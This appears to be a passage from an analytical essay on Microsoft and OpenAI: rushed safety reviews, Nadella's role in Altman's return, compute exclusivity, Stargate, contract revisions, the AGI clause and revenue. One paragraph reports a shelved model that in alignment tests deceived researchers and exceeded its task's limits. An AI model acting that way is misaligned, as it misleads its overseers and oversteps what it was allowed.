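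The OpenAI story includes the steps missing from the Bing story: a competitor's event influenced the release date, the date shortened the testing, and the testing missed something. Seetharaman's sources were unnamed, but OpenAI had partly conceded the point two months earlier. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told The Washington Post that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, while another, unnamed representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the review. Both replies appear in a Verge article copied in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. They can both be true if the staff ran every planned test in less time than they wanted, though tired people working quickly are more likely to miss things.

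Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who had also worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her years there. She also said that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety. In 2024, Held answered such criticism by saying that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

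Two years later OpenAI made the opposite decision. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Journal reported this first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

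OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. Gangwar wrote that the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that a model does without human help. People inside OpenAI found the problem with GPT-4o after its public release, but this time they found the problem beforehand, and the company gave up its release date. That is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI always puts its schedule ahead of safety.

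However, the decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement, so it had plenty of new products to sell. The choice would be harder for a company with nothing else ready and a competitor about to launch.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision and noted that it had recently paused work on other models over similar concerns. But Jackson objected that OpenAI had apparently made the decision alone, and argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The Indian test lends some support to that objection, because even a board shared by two companies did not stop one of them from going ahead without asking.

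## Computing power, control and the changing contract

Microsoft went ahead in India without the safety board's approval, but it could not appoint or dismiss the people who ran OpenAI. It had little control over OpenAI, meaning the right to decide things such as who sits on the board or whether a merger goes ahead. It did have a great deal of influence, because OpenAI was free to refuse its wishes but risked losing money, computers or staff if it did.

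### How Nadella helped restore Altman

Dotan and his colleague Ben Cohen described this influence in *The Biggest Winner in the OpenAI Fiasco* (2023), which The Wall Street Journal published the week Altman returned. Nadella was trying to watch India play Australia in the Cricket World Cup, but he spent the match negotiating and planning for disaster. The blog post *What Satya Nadella gained for Microsoft after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI* summed up the article's portrait of him as a man exercising power without a board seat.

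In January 2026 GeekWire published a more detailed account based on more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, many of which Musk's lawyers had picked to support his case. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Mira Murati, its choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who left with him. Nadella made the offer public on Sunday night. He later estimated the cost of matching the employees' pay and promised shares at roughly $25 billion.

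The offer made the employees' threat to resign believable, since they now had somewhere to go. The directors could still have refused to take Altman back, but they would have been left running a company with few employees. Nadella also had reason to avoid a mass departure, which he told the court in May 2026 would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar.

Altman also consulted Microsoft about who should replace the directors. In a text thread on 21 November, he discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Scott answered one name with "Strong strong no". When the court released the names in 2026, GeekWire reported that the candidate was Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he had opposed both because of their links to Microsoft's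 competitors in AI.

GeekWire had earlier called the thread evidence of something close to a "shadow veto". That fairly describes the two rejections, but Microsoft did not always get its way. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was "too risky", and Summers joined the board anyway. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and OpenAI initially picked none of them, although Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had proposed, later became a director. Nadella answered "None" when a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done if OpenAI had ignored its suggestions.

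Musk's lawyer also asked why nobody on Nadella's list had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with the "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. It was sensible for OpenAI's largest investor to want that, but the board's job was to look after the mission.

### What Microsoft could block

The documents show that Microsoft did control some decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of investors who had together contributed more than half the money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had supplied 85 per cent of the money, so none of them could happen without its consent.

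Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deal, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered OpenAI's later conversion into a more conventional company. So although Microsoft couldn't tell OpenAI what to do, it could stop OpenAI from changing its structure, and that power became very valuable once OpenAI wanted to restructure.

Microsoft's funding also gave it influence over OpenAI's ordinary business decisions. Murati's notes from 2022 recorded $100 million in revenue as the goal people at OpenAI cited most. She testified that Altman had said OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft's investments coming. Her testimony is good evidence of what Altman told his staff but weaker evidence of what Nadella and Scott had demanded, since Altman may have found it useful to blame the target on them. Nadella's texts are more direct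 evidence. In January 2023 Altman asked whether he had a preference about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". The paid version came out on 1 February.

During the crisis, Nadella told CNBC that "something has to change around the governance". Later that month, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on its board. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, after only a few months. The columnist Meyer (2024) welcomed the decision in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

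### Microsoft's other bets

Microsoft depended on OpenAI as well. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. He testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

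So Nadella was worried well before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but the dismissal made him act. Dotan and Renbarger wrote that it convinced him and Microsoft's board that they had to stop relying wholly on OpenAI, and people who knew his thinking told Fortune much the same.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and nearly all the employees of his struggling start-up, Inflection. It paid Inflection about $650 million for a licence to its technology, enough to repay the start-up's investors with some profit. Dotan reported in the Journal, according to the Benton Institute's summary, that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had made this arrangement, which in effect bought Inflection's staff but not the company, to avoid an antitrust review. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead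 Copilot* (Nadella, 2024), Nadella told employees that "there is no franchise value in our industry", meaning that past success would not protect Microsoft.

Dotan and Jin published their article on Nadella's "AI empire" three months later. The audio service Curio lists it under a headline that ends more bluntly, with "OpenAI was just the first step." Suleyman's team was building a possible replacement for OpenAI's models, called MAI-1.

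Dotan's first article for Newcomer, in April 2025, reported that several expensive attempts to train MAI models had produced disappointing results. One attempt used synthetic data, which is training text written by another AI model. Karén Simonyan, who had come from Inflection with Suleyman, complained that this data had "contaminated" the model. The data came from a Microsoft research team under Sébastien Bubeck, and the two teams argued about it in a Slack channel that their colleagues could read. Bubeck later left for OpenAI.

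The weak results may also have been partly due to the contract with OpenAI, which still limited the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model.

The article's most damaging evidence was a slide that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, showed executives in March 2025. It compared the consumer version of Copilot, which had stayed at around 20 million weekly users for a year, with ChatGPT, which had climbed towards 400 million. Dotan and Renbarger presented this as Suleyman's failure, which it partly was. But Copilot had been running on OpenAI's models, so worse technology can't explain much of the gap. A successful MAI model would have made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but might not have attracted more users.

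By then Dotan doubted that Microsoft needed a leading model of its own, since several companies were making excellent ones and Microsoft could buy from any of them. Microsoft kept trying to build one. Suleyman set up a "superintelligence" team in November 2025, after a new contract removed the ban on pursuing AGI, and in March 2026 Nadella moved him from products to model-building full time. Dotan noted that the group's new image generator entered a public ranking in third place, which he called respectable but no threat to Google or OpenAI.

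### The argument over Stargate

OpenAI was also looking for alternatives. On 21 January 2025, while Nadella was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman joined President Trump, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank at the White House to announce Stargate. The venture planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States.

Dotan and Seetharaman reported three days later that the companies had been haggling for months. OpenAI contended that Microsoft could not supply all the computing power it needed, while their agreement made it hard to buy from anyone else. In the podcast episode *The Unraveling of OpenAI and Microsoft's Bromance* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), Dotan said that OpenAI thought Microsoft owed it enough computing power, and that Microsoft answered that going to another supplier would break exclusivity.

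Both could have been right. A contract can bar a customer from buying elsewhere without promising that the supplier will meet every order, which leaves the customer short of supply if its needs grow faster than either side expected. Whether Microsoft had made such a promise depends on wording the companies have not published. OpenAI's executives also complained that competing AI developers could buy computing power wherever they found it.

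Microsoft had good reason to be careful. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI are haggling over the tech giant's stake* (Confino, 2024). A data centre takes years to pay for itself, and if OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would be left with the buildings and the chips.

Dotan's explanation was that OpenAI was pursuing AGI while Microsoft wanted a return on its investment. Plenty of evidence supports this. Fortune (2024) quoted Altman telling students at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay its bills on the way to AGI. At Microsoft, Smith sent the board a memo in January 2023 that projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. Hood had written in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure.

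This contrast is slightly overstated. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He needed Microsoft's returns to look good so that it would invest again. Microsoft, in turn, began pursuing AGI itself almost as soon as the contract allowed. The disagreement in January 2025 was probably less about goals than about how much to spend, how soon, and who would bear the loss if the spending proved a mistake.

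Dotan doubted that Microsoft and OpenAI would separate fully, even though he and Seetharaman had written that the companies were drifting apart and would rely on each other less.

### One data centre under four sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI wants a large new data centre in Texas to train its next model.

Before January 2025, Microsoft's exclusivity meant that OpenAI had to ask it for any new data centre. If Microsoft agreed, OpenAI would rent the centre as part of Azure. If Microsoft refused, or offered something smaller two years later, OpenAI could wait or seek Microsoft's permission to use another company. Even if Oracle had land, power and chips available, OpenAI could not use them without that permission.

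The companies changed this rule the same day that OpenAI announced Stargate, giving Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI still had to bring the Texas project to Microsoft first, but if Microsoft declined, OpenAI could go to Oracle. Microsoft could no longer leave OpenAI without the computers, though it could still take any project it found attractive. Oracle risked spending months planning a centre and then losing it to Microsoft.

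In October 2025 the companies agreed to end Microsoft's right of first refusal on each new project, as Microsoft (2025) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI. OpenAI could now take the Texas project to Oracle without asking Microsoft first. In return, OpenAI contracted in the same agreement to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

OpenAI could use the finished data centre to train models or run ChatGPT. It generally could not use the centre to sell models through an API, the connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model, because those sales had to run on Azure. Some months later, when OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI spelled this out in another joint statement, which said that Azure would host any "stateless" API requests that came out of the Amazon partnership, meaning requests that a model answers without keeping a record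 of earlier ones. Microsoft would also get a share of the revenue from OpenAI's deals with other cloud companies.

The agreement of 27 April 2026 removed the restriction on sales. OpenAI can now serve all its products from any company's cloud, so it can train the model at the data centre in Texas and sell it to businesses from there. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities" (Microsoft, 2026). Read literally, this means Microsoft still gets a product first if it could support it but would rather not. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took the phrase to mean "unable or unwilling", which is more likely what the companies intended. Foley also pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

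### The 27 per cent stake and the AGI clause

OpenAI wanted the October 2025 agreement to give it both freedom to buy computers and Microsoft's consent to its restructuring. It had announced in December 2024 that it would give up its capped-profit structure, a change Microsoft could veto. Negotiations over Microsoft's share had begun in autumn 2024 and took about a year, with Goldman Sachs advising OpenAI and Morgan Stanley advising Microsoft. The companies signed a preliminary memorandum on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to finish.

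Microsoft ended up with roughly 27 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that also commits itself to a social purpose). The stake was worth about $135 billion, which valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Microsoft would have held 32.5 per cent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which had brought in new owners. Its earlier 49 per cent was a share of capped profits, while the new stake has no cap, so the lower percentage does not mean that Microsoft's share fell. On paper, the new stake was already worth more than the $92 billion return in Smith's memo.

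The companies also rewrote the AGI clause, which had tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early. A declaration could have cut Microsoft off from the technology it had paid for. The clause served the founders' aim of keeping AGI out of the hands of a single company, but it also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft in negotiations.

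Under the new agreement, OpenAI could no longer decide on its own that it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have until 2030. Model weights did not count as research, so Microsoft would keep those.

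Six months later the companies removed most of what was left. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI. The April announcement doesn't cover the research methods, so the panel may still have to decide that question.

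This contract is much safer for Microsoft. It also means that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate investor, would no longer lose access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI reached AGI, as it might have under the original terms.

### Ten billion dollars in a quarter

Microsoft's accounts now make it possible to test what Dotan expected. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total. That was more than it made from Windows licences and Surface devices together. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) cites the company's annual filing, which gives $24.1 billion for the year to June, an average of $6 billion a quarter. The September figure was about two-thirds higher than that average, even though OpenAI had been free to buy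 elsewhere for nearly a year.

Dotan was right that the companies wouldn't separate fully. He and Seetharaman also expected them to rely on each other less, but only OpenAI has become less dependent. It can now choose its suppliers, while Microsoft needs OpenAI's money more than it did. Microsoft's filings suggest that about 70 per cent of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. In 2023 Nadella worried about losing access to OpenAI's models. He has secured that access until 2032, but Microsoft could still lose OpenAI as a customer.

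Some of the $10 billion may come from commitments OpenAI made to get out of the old contract, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI would choose Azure today. Microsoft's annual figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and the quarterly one presumably does too, so not all of it is payment for computing. Azure brought in $33.2 billion that quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), so OpenAI accounted for at most 30 per cent of Azure's revenue. None of these figures shows how much of OpenAI's computing now runs on other companies' machines.

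OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was also about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's figures in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (Kitson, 2026). Microsoft's charges to OpenAI were therefore roughly equal to everything OpenAI earned from customers, before it paid its staff or any other cloud company. OpenAI doesn't always pay Microsoft at once, and at the end of June it owed $6 billion.
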